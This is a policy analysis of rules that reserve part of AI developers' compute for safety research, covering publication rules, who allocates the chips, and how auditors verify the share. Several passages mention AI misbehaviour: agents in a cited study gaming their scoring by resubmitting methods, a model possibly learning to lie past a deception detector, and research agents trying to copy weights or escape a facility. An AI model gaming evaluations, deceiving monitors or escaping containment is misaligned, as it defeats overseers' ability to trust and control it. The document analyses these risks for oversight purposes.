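| Method | Who draws the line | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| List in a statute | The legislature | Describe a job in the list's terms |
| Judgement case by case | Auditors | Leave out what the result is worth to the company |
| Compulsory publication | Nobody in advance | Publish late, or withhold the useful part |
| Handing the compute to outsiders | Outside researchers | Pick recipients whose work helps the company |

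With a list, developers know in advance what will count, but the field changes quickly. At the three conferences, resistance to adversarial attacks was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and tests for dangerous capabilities and deception grew from almost nothing. A list written in 2022 would probably have included human feedback and might have left out control. An agency could update the list, but developers would lobby over every entry.

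Auditors can examine the work itself. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capabilities research, because the developer knows far more and most projects probably mix the two. It still considers an auditor-judged rule a serious alternative to its own. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's frontier models. The government would then adjust the safety compute minimum based on that estimate.

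Estimating capability gains would be difficult, since a finding can turn out to be useful a year later. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique could help malicious users. A similar note on capability gains would give auditors a starting point, although the developer would write it.

Under AI Futures Project's rule, a developer can also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This stops the company from steering the work towards its next product. Safety research still has to be distinguished from capabilities research, because outsiders' safety work can also advance capabilities, and someone has to decide which organisations qualify.

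### The publication rule

AI Futures Project prefers compulsory publication, which it thinks could make it unnecessary to classify each job. The rule would work as follows:

1. The government sets a low minimum, such as 5 percent of a developer's compute. It should be low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research.
2. The developer publishes the results of every job that runs on this compute, along with the code.
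3. Exceptions approved in advance let it withhold some code, for example code that would reveal a model's architecture.
4. A safety researcher who wants to withhold more can appeal to outside auditors, who rule on each case. The auditors can see the original records, and their instructions are to make sure that any capability progress is published.
5. The government adjusts these terms until the rule produces safety progress without much capability progress, and then raises the minimum.

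The rule relies on competition between developers. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its rivals. Publication would also make blatant cheating easy to spot.

The deterrent is weaker than it appears. The law requires developers to set aside the compute anyway, so a developer that uses it for capability research gives up only the safety research it could have done instead. If the developer places little value on that research, even a shared capability gain may look attractive.

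AI Futures Project does not give a deadline for publication. With rivals only a few months behind, a developer that could wait six months before publishing might keep most of its advantage.

The fourth step also depends on the distinction between safety and capability research. Auditors have to recognise capability progress in the passages that a company wants to remove, which is a smaller and probably more manageable task than deciding whether a whole project is safety research.

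#### What publication costs

The main drawback, which AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that developers may keep their production code and newest algorithms out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them. Researchers would then study older or simplified models, and a safeguard that worked on those might fail on the model the company uses. Allowing more exceptions would make the experiments more realistic, but it would also make capability research easier to hide.

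Some safety work is a poor fit for publication. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, but note that research on resisting attacks can show attackers what to try. Monitors read customers' conversations, so publishing the monitors' output would seriously breach customers' privacy.

Even with published code, outsiders may not be able to check a result if the experiment used a model that only the developer has. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which addresses one of the main machine-learning conferences, finds that reproducibility failures are concentrated among the most consequential claims.

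In a scheme confined to the United States, AI Futures Project would require publication only for safety research, because publishing all AI research would give American methods to foreign competitors. But any capability gain from the reserved compute would still reach those competitors through the published safety research.

### A deception detector under the rule

Suppose a team at the example facility spends 2 million accelerator-hours of the reserved share on a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers the model seems to represent as false. The team then finds that if reinforcement learning uses the detector to lower the score of every flagged answer, the model also learns programming faster. The next large training run, which would use 50,000 chips for 90 days, then needs 10 percent less compute, a saving of 10.8 million accelerator-hours.

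A statutory list that included detecting deception would cover the first use but probably not the second. An auditor judging the case would have to divide 2 million hours between two purposes that relied on the same experiments. Under the publication rule, all 2 million hours count, but the developer has to publish both findings. It may withhold code that reveals the architecture. If it also asks to remove the training result, the auditors should refuse, because the rule requires that progress to be public.

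Rivals then save compute too, but the developer still saves 10.8 million hours on its own run, more than five times what the research used. If the team had suspected this in advance, the company could have run the training experiment on its ordinary capability compute and kept the result secret. The rule would probably push the most valuable capability ideas out of the reserved share and leave the less valuable ones in.

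The pressure would grow under AI Futures Project's full proposal, which leaves 5 percent of compute for capability research and puts 25 percent under the publication rule. Researchers short of chips could turn to a pool five times as large if they published their work. Rival companies could do the same and build on each other's published work, which might speed up the whole industry. In Gan's model, this spillover also changes the cost of the reserved share.

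The second use could also make the detector worse. If a model loses points whenever the detector flags it, the model might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Publication would at least let outside researchers look for this, if they had a model similar enough to test.

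## Who gets to use the reserved compute

After a rule sets the size of the reserved share and the kinds of work that count, someone still has to choose the projects. Control of the share can matter as much as its size. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of compute, but the team did not control the chips, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

### Five possible controllers

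The developer's own safety teams are the simplest choice. They know the models, they can work on unreleased ones without new security arrangements, and their findings can go straight into the next training run. But their managers also run the business. A team assigned 5,000 chips could lose them for two weeks before a big release, and few employees would report their employer over it.

A separate internal board could control the compute budget and protect it from those managers, while keeping trade secrets inside the company. But the company appoints the board's members and can replace them. Groups inside a company can also lose their influence after a quarrel, as the Superalignment team apparently did after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

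An outside panel of researchers could judge internal and external proposals on the same terms, so a university group with a better idea could get compute ahead of the company's own team. However, panels are slow, and many people qualified to serve on one have worked for a developer or hope to get compute themselves.

A government institute could direct the reserved compute to questions that no company has a commercial reason to study, and could stop five developers from running the same experiment. Its staff could also hold security clearances. The weakness is that a new government might divert the compute to military testing or to helping domestic companies.

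Under the rule that AI Futures Project proposes, non-profits could receive donated compute. They are the group least involved in the developer's commercial plans, but many are too small to run thousands of chips. A developer that chooses the recipients can also favour friendly ones, and a non-profit that needs next year's donation has a reason to soften its criticism.

A law could combine these approaches. At the example facility, the developer's teams might control 3,000 of the 5,000 safety chips, and an outside panel could award the other 2,000 to anyone with a good proposal. That would keep some work close to the newest models without leaving every decision to the developer.

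### What makes an allocation usable

Suppose two developers each reserve 5 percent of the compute at a facility like the example, or 43.8 million accelerator-hours a year. One gives its safety researchers a dedicated block of chips, while the other lets them use whatever chips are idle.

| Term | Dedicated block | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000, joined by fast links | At most 100 together |
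| Time | Guaranteed all year | The developer takes chips back every four hours on average |
| Models | The newest checkpoints, including weights | Older models, and the newest only through the public product |
| Unused hours | Carry over to the next quarter | Lapse every week |
| Hours left after interruptions | 43.8 million | 32.9 million |

The last row is based on the assumption that each interruption destroys half an hour of unsaved work and that restarting takes another half hour. Together these take up a quarter of the time.

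An experiment to find out whether a change in reinforcement learning stops a model from hiding its reasoning might train the model on 4,000 chips for 30 days, which takes 2.88 million accelerator-hours. Researchers with the dedicated block could run it 12 times in a year and still have 1,000 chips for smaller work. On 100 spare chips, a single run would take 3.3 years, or 4.4 years with the interruptions. Spare capacity is much better suited to short, separate jobs, such as running a finished model through thousands of test tasks.

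The researchers with spare capacity cannot examine the newest model's internals, so their interpretability work would be limited to earlier models. Old chips with too little memory for the newest model would limit them in the same way.

The rule on when unused hours lapse needs some care. If they lapsed every week, a team that spent two weeks fixing a bug would lose about 1.7 million hours and would have a reason to run pointless jobs in the meantime. If they never lapsed, a developer could hold back chips for years by telling researchers their turn would come.

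Since a law could hardly specify every one of these terms, it could require the developer to give safety researchers the same mix of chips, the same priority and the same models as its capability researchers, and to justify any exceptions.

### How the US Department of Energy divides its supercomputers

The Department of Energy has long rationed time on its supercomputers. Two of the fastest are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. Researchers can apply for time through three channels. INCITE (2024), the policy document for the largest channel, describes how the hours are split.

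| Channel | Share of the time | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers of the two computing centres, after peer review | Once a year |
| ALCC | About 30% | The department's Office of Science, after peer review | Once a year |
| Director's discretion | Up to 10% | Managers of each centre | At any time |

The ALCC programme favours work close to the department's mission and responses to national emergencies. Its share now varies between 10 and 30 percent of each machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. In 2025 the programme awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (Department of Energy, 2025). A node is one of the computers that make up a machine, and each node on Frontier holds four accelerators.

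INCITE is open to researchers from any country. For 2026 it received 143 proposals, which together requested more than 141 million node-hours, and awarded time to 75 projects, according to OLCF (2026), the computing centre at Oak Ridge. A typical award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. An award of 1 million node-hours on Frontier is 4 million accelerator-hours, so the example facility's 5 percent would cover about 11 awards of that size.

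One lead reviewer and two others assess each INCITE proposal for scientific merit, and a panel of experts in the field then ranks it. Computing staff check whether the team's software can use the machine well, but a proposal cannot win on that alone. The managers then pick from the top of the ranking and often trim requests so that more projects can run. They consider early-career researchers separately and set aside 10 percent of the computing time for them.

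INCITE awards all its hours at the start and keeps none in reserve. A project that uses up its award can keep submitting jobs, but they run at lower priority. Under OLCF's published rules, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its award by 1 May can lose up to 30 percent of its remaining hours, and on 1 September the maximum rises to 75 percent. A project with 1 million hours that had used only 50,000 by May could therefore lose 285,000.

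ALCC makes similar cuts on 1 November and 1 March, although a team can ask for an exemption (DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*). *Allocation Reductions*, from NERSC, another of the department's computing centres, explains that many projects fall behind early in the year while others quickly run short of hours. Gradual cuts move the hours to people who can use them without punishing a team for one bad week.

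This system would transfer fairly well to a reserved share, with some changes. INCITE is too slow on its own, so quick decisions need a separate pool. INCITE's call for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, more than six months before the winners could start, and by then an AI model that was the newest when the proposal was written might well have been superseded. In 2020, ALCC supplied 2,328,000 node-hours for 21 projects through a COVID-19 consortium (OLCF, 2021). A safety reserve could similarly keep hours for the weeks after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

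The other change would give a developer's managers the final decision over only the discretionary tenth. The Oak Ridge and Argonne managers can overrule the reviewers, but unlike a developer's managers, they have no product that a proposed study might discredit. Limiting the developer's control would therefore be safer. At the example facility, dividing the safety chips 60-30-10 would leave 3,000 for open competition, 1,500 for a public authority's priorities, and 500 for the developer to assign as it liked.

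### Compute for outside safety researchers

Researchers outside the companies can already get some compute for safety work through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000.

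The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and gave each shortlisted applicant an adviser to help improve the plan. A panel that excluded the advisers then assessed the full proposals. But each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The funders include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers may have some say over research that could criticise their models.

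The grants can include cloud computing and credits for querying commercial models. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helped fund the first round, put the cloud credits at up to £5 million. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound and $3 an accelerator-hour, that would buy about 2.2 million accelerator-hours, or a twentieth of the 5 percent reserved at the example facility. Even if researchers had spent all £27 million on accelerator time, they would have got only about a quarter of the reserved compute.

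The supply is also irregular. The UK AI Security Institute said in February that another round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A reserved share would at least be available every year.

Safety researchers can also apply to INCITE, since it is open to AI projects, but none of the ten awards that OLCF highlights for 2026 is about AI safety.

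### The shortage of people and ideas

Extra chips would achieve little if safety research mainly lacks people who know how to use them. AI Futures Project's eventual 25 percent share would be 25,000 chips at the example facility. If the developer employed 200 safety researchers, each would have 125 chips running day and night. A researcher who spends most of the week reading transcripts could not use that many. Theorists need even fewer chips, and the Alignment Project's 60 grants include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

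The evidence is mixed. METR has struggled to hire even with plenty of money, which supports the objection. But the Superalignment team had requests for compute refused, which suggests that at least one strong team had more ideas than it had compute to test. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that many people want to do this work. They are weaker evidence of good ideas, because the institute shortlisted only about one in eight, though it may have turned down some good proposals for lack of money.

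### Automated researchers

Developers short of researchers could also have AI agents do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic.

The agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, in small models with published weights. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one accelerator. Separate software scored the model, and the agents shared their scores and code before the next round.

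A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one of them. They rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

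For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

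Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

A smaller trial was closer to what a developer might do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which may have inflated its score.

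Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. They caution that a model trying harder to avoid detection could do worse things.

#### How much compute agents could use

The study used very little compute. If each of the 1,601 methods trained for half an hour, training took about 800 accelerator-hours in total, which 5,000 chips supply in about ten minutes. Scoring the models and running the agents took additional compute.

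A developer could run far more agents. Each agent costs $4 an hour to run, equivalent to about 1.3 chips at $3 an accelerator-hour, and needs one more chip for its experiments. The example facility's 5,000 safety chips could therefore keep about 2,100 agents working all year, so a shortage of staff need not leave chips idle.

The 2,000th agent might not find anything new, because agents working on the same failure tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised, so people still have to build several good tests for each failure. Harder failures may need more compute per idea, because some appear only when a model works for days.

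Some important questions have no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. AI agents could then produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would wrongly believe its next model was safe. Extra compute would make this worse if agents used it to produce papers faster than anyone could check them.

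The study is good evidence against the absorption objection, but only for failures that researchers can already measure. Work on other failures is still short of people and ideas, and the first extra compute hours may be best used to help people build tests for them.

AI agents that can do research also affect who should control the reserved compute. An outside group with chips but no advanced model to do the research would achieve less with the same compute time than the developer's own team. A fair allocation would let outside groups spend part of their compute time running the developer's models as research assistants.

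### Outsiders and unreleased models

Some experiments need an unreleased model, for example to find out which stage of training taught it to deceive. Giving outsiders the weights makes theft easier, and some safety research needs a version without safeguards, which would be especially dangerous if stolen.

In OpenAI's summer pilot, company employees accompanied the two outside researchers. That would be impractical for a scheme the size of the Alignment Project, where 60 teams of four would bring in 240 people.

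The Department of Energy's computing centres routinely let outsiders use their machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) gives each user a personal account with one-time passwords, requires users to reapply every year, and reserves the right to monitor all activity without notice. It also checks users' nationality for projects with controlled data. But it bans classified information from these systems, and INCITE, the department's programme for allocating computing time, warns that the centres "cannot guarantee zero risks" to stored information. A developer whose checkpoint is the subject of the research cannot keep it off the shared machines the way the centres can with their most sensitive material.

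Access could depend on what each experiment requires. Many projects would work as well with an older model or one with published weights. Others only need to query the new model. For interpretability research, outside researchers could submit code to run inside the facility and receive only the results.

A daily limit on the size of those results would slow copying. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A project that could send out only a gigabyte a day would need almost three years to copy it, but 60 projects working together would need 17 days. The limit would therefore have to cover all projects combined, with closer checks on unusually large transfers.

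Developers could also use security as an excuse to turn away critics. An outside body could vet each researcher once on behalf of all developers, and hear appeals from researchers whom a company has refused. Government institutes are well placed to do this because they can run background checks.

Automated researchers add another risk, because an outsider's agent might try to copy the weights or break out of the facility even if the outsider is honest. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to stop the agents from accessing their hidden benchmark. If unreleased weights were on the same machines, the developer would also have to isolate the network and let someone outside the project test that isolation before the agents started work.

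## How the reserved share can be audited

A compute auditor has to check that the chips ran the jobs the developer reports, and that the jobs labeled as safety research really are safety research. The facility's computers already record most of what an auditor needs to trace the jobs. Checking the labels requires people who can read the code and question the staff who wrote it.

### The records a facility already keeps

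Every large facility runs a scheduler, the software that decides which job gets which chips and when. Its log records the chips each job used, when the job started and ended, and which account launched it. Staff usually label each job, for example with a project name. Other systems measure electricity and network traffic, and the finance department keeps the invoices.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves out |
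|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Which account used how many chips, and for how long | Why the job ran |
| Job label | The project or purpose that staff gave | Whether they gave the right one |
| Power readings | Whether chips were busy | Whose job kept them busy |
| Network readings | How much data moved between chips, and in or out of the site | What the data was for |
| Invoices | What the developer bought or rented, and from whom | How it used the chips |

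Dean and Larsen would require a fuller log. Research jobs would come with their code and data sets. For jobs that run a finished model, the log would name the model, count the tokens (pieces of text) and record whether the output later went into training. It would also link each job to any further jobs or agents it started. Without those links, a small job labeled as safety work could launch a hundred large ones for another purpose.

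The log will have gaps even at an honest company, because some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their text. An auditor cannot read those transcripts, so a developer could disguise its own research as such a customer's work. Matching the customer's account to payments from a real outside business would catch crude attempts.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has used records of this kind to estimate its own safety share. Compute allocation is one of three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and that the share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives the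 week as 13 to 20 July.

Anthropic called the estimates conservative because it classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, and that laboratories have no standard method for producing such figures.

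The choice of week could matter as much as the choice of labels. The example facility has 55,000 research chips, of which 5,000 do safety work. Suppose one safety experiment uses 4,000 of those 5,000 for a month, and capability researchers borrow them for the rest of the quarter. Safety would account for 9.1 percent of research compute in a week during the experiment and 1.8 percent in any other week. Each figure would be accurate for its week but would misrepresent the quarter as a whole.

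Anthropic's financial accounts do not separate safety from other research, so they are little help in checking the estimate. But since Anthropic can sort one week's jobs by purpose, it can presumably do the same for the rest of the year. It plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these measurements, which would give outsiders a way to check how the jobs are labeled.

### Counting the chips

An audit should start with a list of every chip the developer owned or rented during the period. Ownership records alone would miss the rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates the compute five leading developers use, treats use and ownership separately because some developers mostly rent.

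The list also has to cover every site. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that in October 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on a million Amazon chips at Project Rainier, a data centre spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD. The auditor therefore needs a published table for converting each type of chip into a common unit, and should check that the developer has not changed the table since the last report.

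A compute auditor could ask each cloud operator directly how many chips it supplied to the developer and when, just as financial auditors confirm a company's cash with its bank instead of relying on the company's own statement. For chips that the developer owns, the auditor could compare purchase invoices with serial numbers in a random selection of racks. Epoch AI's estimates offer a rough outside check. They are too imprecise to prove that a developer has hidden chips, but a declared total far below the estimate would need an explanation.

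### Reconciling the hours

The auditor next compares the hours that the chips could have supplied with the hours in the log. At the example facility, a quarter's accounts might look like this:

| One quarter | Accelerator-hours | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 219.0 million | 100,000 |
| Jobs in the scheduler log | 197.1 million | 90,000 |
| Spares, repairs and other idle time | 15.3 million | 7,000 |
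| Unexplained | 6.6 million | 3,000 |

If the rule requires a 5 percent share for safety, the auditor cannot ignore an unexplained 3 percent of the facility's compute. In a facility with 100,000 chips, that gap equals 3,000 chips running all quarter, while the whole safety allocation is only 5,000.

Idle time needs checking too, because a developer could run unlogged jobs on chips that it reports as idle. Power readings can expose this. If a busy chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one 0.4, the site would draw 7 megawatts more than expected if the 7,000 chips reported as idle were really working. That is about 5 percent of the site's total. Normal changes in workload could hide that difference at the main meter, but meters on individual racks would make it much easier to spot.

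### Sampling the jobs

The auditor can't read the code for every job, so it checks a sample. The developer must submit its labels before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise it could correct the labels on only the selected jobs. The developer could also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the jobs, but any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint.

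Each job's chance of selection should be proportional to the hours it used. To do this, the auditor can number all the hours that the developer claims for safety, from 1 to 10.95 million for the example facility's 5 percent reserved share in a quarter, then pick 60 numbers at random and examine the job that each falls in. If one mislabelled job accounts for 5 percent of the claimed hours, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of picking it at least once. If the auditor instead drew 60 times from a list of 1,000 jobs, with each job equally likely, the chance would be about 6 percent.

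In general, let *m* be the fraction of claimed hours that are mislabelled, *q* the probability that a reviewer who examines a mislabelled job recognises it, and *n* the number of draws. A single draw exposes a mislabelled job with probability *mq*. The chance that *n* draws expose at least one is

1 − (1 − *mq*)ⁿ.

With *m* at 5 percent, the results are:

| Draws | Reviewer recognises every mislabelled job (*q* = 1) | Reviewer recognises half of them (*q* = 0.5) |
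|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 95% |

A reviewer who misses half the bad jobs therefore has to examine about twice as many to be equally sure of finding one.

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that describes about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. If an auditor examined 30 safety jobs on the same schedule, the chance of exposing a developer that mislabelled 5 percent of its hours would be 53 percent in one round and 99 percent over six rounds, assuming the weaker reviewer. Frequent small samples therefore work well against a developer that persistently mislabels its hours.

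The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose the reviewer always recognises half the mislabelled jobs, because they are crude fakes, and never recognises the other half, because they are well disguised. The average *q* is still 0.5, and sixty draws still have a 78 percent chance of exposing a mislabelled job. But the auditor will never find the disguised half, however many jobs it samples. Using reviewers with different backgrounds would help more than drawing a larger sample.

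#### Finding a bad job and measuring the share

Suppose the auditor examines 60 jobs and finds one mislabelled. The estimate is that 1.7 percent of the claimed hours are mislabelled, but with so small a sample the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 8.9 percent, even if the reviewer recognises every mislabelled job. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the upper end doubles to about 18 percent. The auditor can conclude that the report contains an error, but can tell little about whether the developer still met its minimum.

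Measuring the share takes a much larger sample. The auditor would need to draw about 1,800 jobs to estimate a 5 percent mislabelling rate to within one percentage point. If each job took one person two days to examine, 60 jobs would occupy two reviewers for a quarter, and 1,800 jobs would occupy nearly 60 reviewers. A precise measurement at even one developer could take more people than METR employs.

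Safety research has no agreed boundary, so reviewers will sometimes reject a job that another competent person would accept. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine safety jobs, a sample of 60 jobs from an honest company has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one rejection, the same as the chance of catching a company that mislabeled 5 percent. A second reviewer should therefore examine every rejected job without knowing what the first one decided, and a single rejection should lead to a larger sample rather than a fine.

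The number of draws is partly a political choice. In early 1963, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. A compute law could avoid haggling over the number by setting a detection standard, such as a 95 percent chance of exposing a developer that mislabels a twentieth of its safety hours. The auditor could then work out the sample size from its reviewers' record on test cases.

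### Reading the code and asking the staff

For each job in the sample, a reviewer would read the code, look at the data and find out what question the experiment was supposed to answer. The reviewer would then check the results. If a job supposedly tested whether a model hides its reasoning, someone should have measured that and recorded the result.

The reviewer should also trace what happened to the output. If a checkpoint from a safety experiment later becomes the starting point for a commercial model, that is a strong sign that the work also served capability research. Ideas are harder to trace than files, since an engineer can reuse a remembered result in another project without copying anything.

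AI models can help classify the large number of jobs. Dean and Larsen propose that developers use both AI and human judgement to do this. An auditor could have a model sort the whole log, have people examine the random sample, and compare the results. If the model wrongly labelled a tenth of the sampled hours as safety research, the auditor could use that error rate to correct the total. Using only AI would be riskier, particularly if the developer's own model judged work done by other copies of itself. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

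Interviews can reveal problems that the log doesn't show. A safety researcher can tell the auditor whether the promised chips arrived on time and whether managers took them back before a release. An infrastructure engineer may know that someone relabeled a project the week before the quarter ended. The auditor should choose whom to interview, for the same reason that it chooses the jobs.

### Publishing the result

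Dean and Larsen want each public disclosure to include the overall allocation, the method behind it, the chip-conversion table, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, with an estimated error rate. A developer would be most tempted to leave out the error rate. A reported safety share of 5.2 percent appears to meet a 5 percent minimum, but if the error is one percentage point either way, the true share could be as low as 4.2 percent.

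One proposal is for developers to publish their reserved share through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They could start by including it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later put it in their financial reports or wherever a new law requires. The rationale is that a chief executive who is liable for the figure will want people inside the company to check it first.

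A report can be wrong even if nobody lies, because staff who know that managers want a higher safety share may count every doubtful case as safety work. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that companies state explicitly that they have not misclassified capability work or moved it to outside compute. The board can investigate a specific statement before it signs, and a court can test it afterwards.

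### How a report can mislead

| Problem | Example | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Product training appears as alignment research | Random samples, and tracing where the output went |
| Compute outside the inventory | A contractor generates training data on its own chips | Confirmation from operators, data invoices, and the history of each new model |
| Padding | The same test runs thousands of times to fill the quota | A search for repeated jobs, and questions about who used the results |
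| Shifting between periods | Safety work is bunched into the weeks the auditor examines | Continuous logs and unannounced choice of weeks |

Compute outside the inventory is the hardest of these to find from the developer's own logs, because the work never appears there. The auditor can instead start from each new model and check its training data, experiments and checkpoints against the logged jobs, which should account for all of them. If a developer trained a model on a billion graded programming attempts and its log contains only half of them, the rest came from somewhere else. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An auditor could check that promise against payments to contractors.

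A lab can easily pad its reserved share with needless jobs, and this is hard to prove because good researchers also repeat experiments to confirm results, and many honest experiments fail. A sensible auditor would pay little attention to failure and look instead for jobs whose results nobody opened. Interviews can also reveal padding, since researchers who are short of chips will notice if thousands of chips are rerunning last month's test.

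A developer can shift work to an earlier or later period. For example, it could generate a large stock of training data shortly before a limit on capability research begins and use it afterwards. AI Futures Project identifies this loophole in a complete pause on research. The auditor could record how much unused training data the developer holds on the first day of the limit and ask for an account of it later.

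Dean and Larsen argue that a determined developer could defeat their basic method, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, the method is accurate enough to check some rules but not others. In their illustration of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and an error of six points would hardly hide that drop. At the example facility, however, six points is 6,000 chips, more than the entire 5 percent safety minimum. A low minimum takes little of the developer's compute but is therefore hard to verify from the totals. The auditor would have to concentrate on the jobs inside the reserved share, where a 6 percent error is only 300 chips.

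### What technical verification adds

An auditor who relies on the developer's logs needs a way to check that they are genuine. Technical verification provides evidence from equipment that the developer does not fully control. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on what governments could check, says that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified already or in the near future. The methods for doing this are at very different stages of development.

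| Method | Can it tell training from inference? | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's view of the workload | Usually | Operators already collect usage data for billing and maintenance |
| Attested hardware | Yes, if the chip proves which program it ran | Basic attestation exists; proof of how a whole facility used its chips is still in development |
| Network taps | Often, from the pattern of traffic | Mostly research designs |
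| Shavit's chip monitoring | Yes, for large training runs | A proposal |

A cloud operator can see how heavily each chip is used and how much data passes between chips. Gan cites a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues for the finding that this is enough to distinguish training from inference. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while serving customers produces many short exchanges with the outside world. The operator's records would also show changes in how chips are used, which a list of chips would not. For example, Albergotti reported that Anthropic used some of Project Rainier's chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more computing power.

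An operator might still mistake reinforcement learning for inference, since both mostly involve running a model. The operator's evidence is also less independent when the developer owns the chips or the operator has invested in the developer.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes attested hardware as a step beyond ordinary data-centre logs. The chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software it is running. An auditor can check that statement without seeing the model. Some chips already on sale can do a limited version of this, mainly to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the system processing their data. Extending it to a complete account of what 100,000 chips did for three months is a much larger task.

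A network tap is a device on the network cables that records traffic or a fingerprint of it. An auditor could later rerun a small part of a declared job on separate machines and check whether the data it produces match the tap's record. That would make it hard to invent a log entry afterward. But a tap could also give an intruder a copy of the model, so the developer and the auditor would both have to trust whoever built the tap.

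Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on, and that developers keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the fingerprints against that record, partly by rerunning short stretches of training. A series of fingerprints would also distinguish training from inference, because the weights change only during training. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about.

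Shavit designed the scheme to enforce rules on large training runs, and it suits them because a run on 50,000 chips leaves traces almost everywhere. It is poorly suited to auditing a reserved share because many safety experiments are small, and others only run a finished model to see how it behaves. The scheme would be more useful for checking that a developer had not hidden a large capability run elsewhere.

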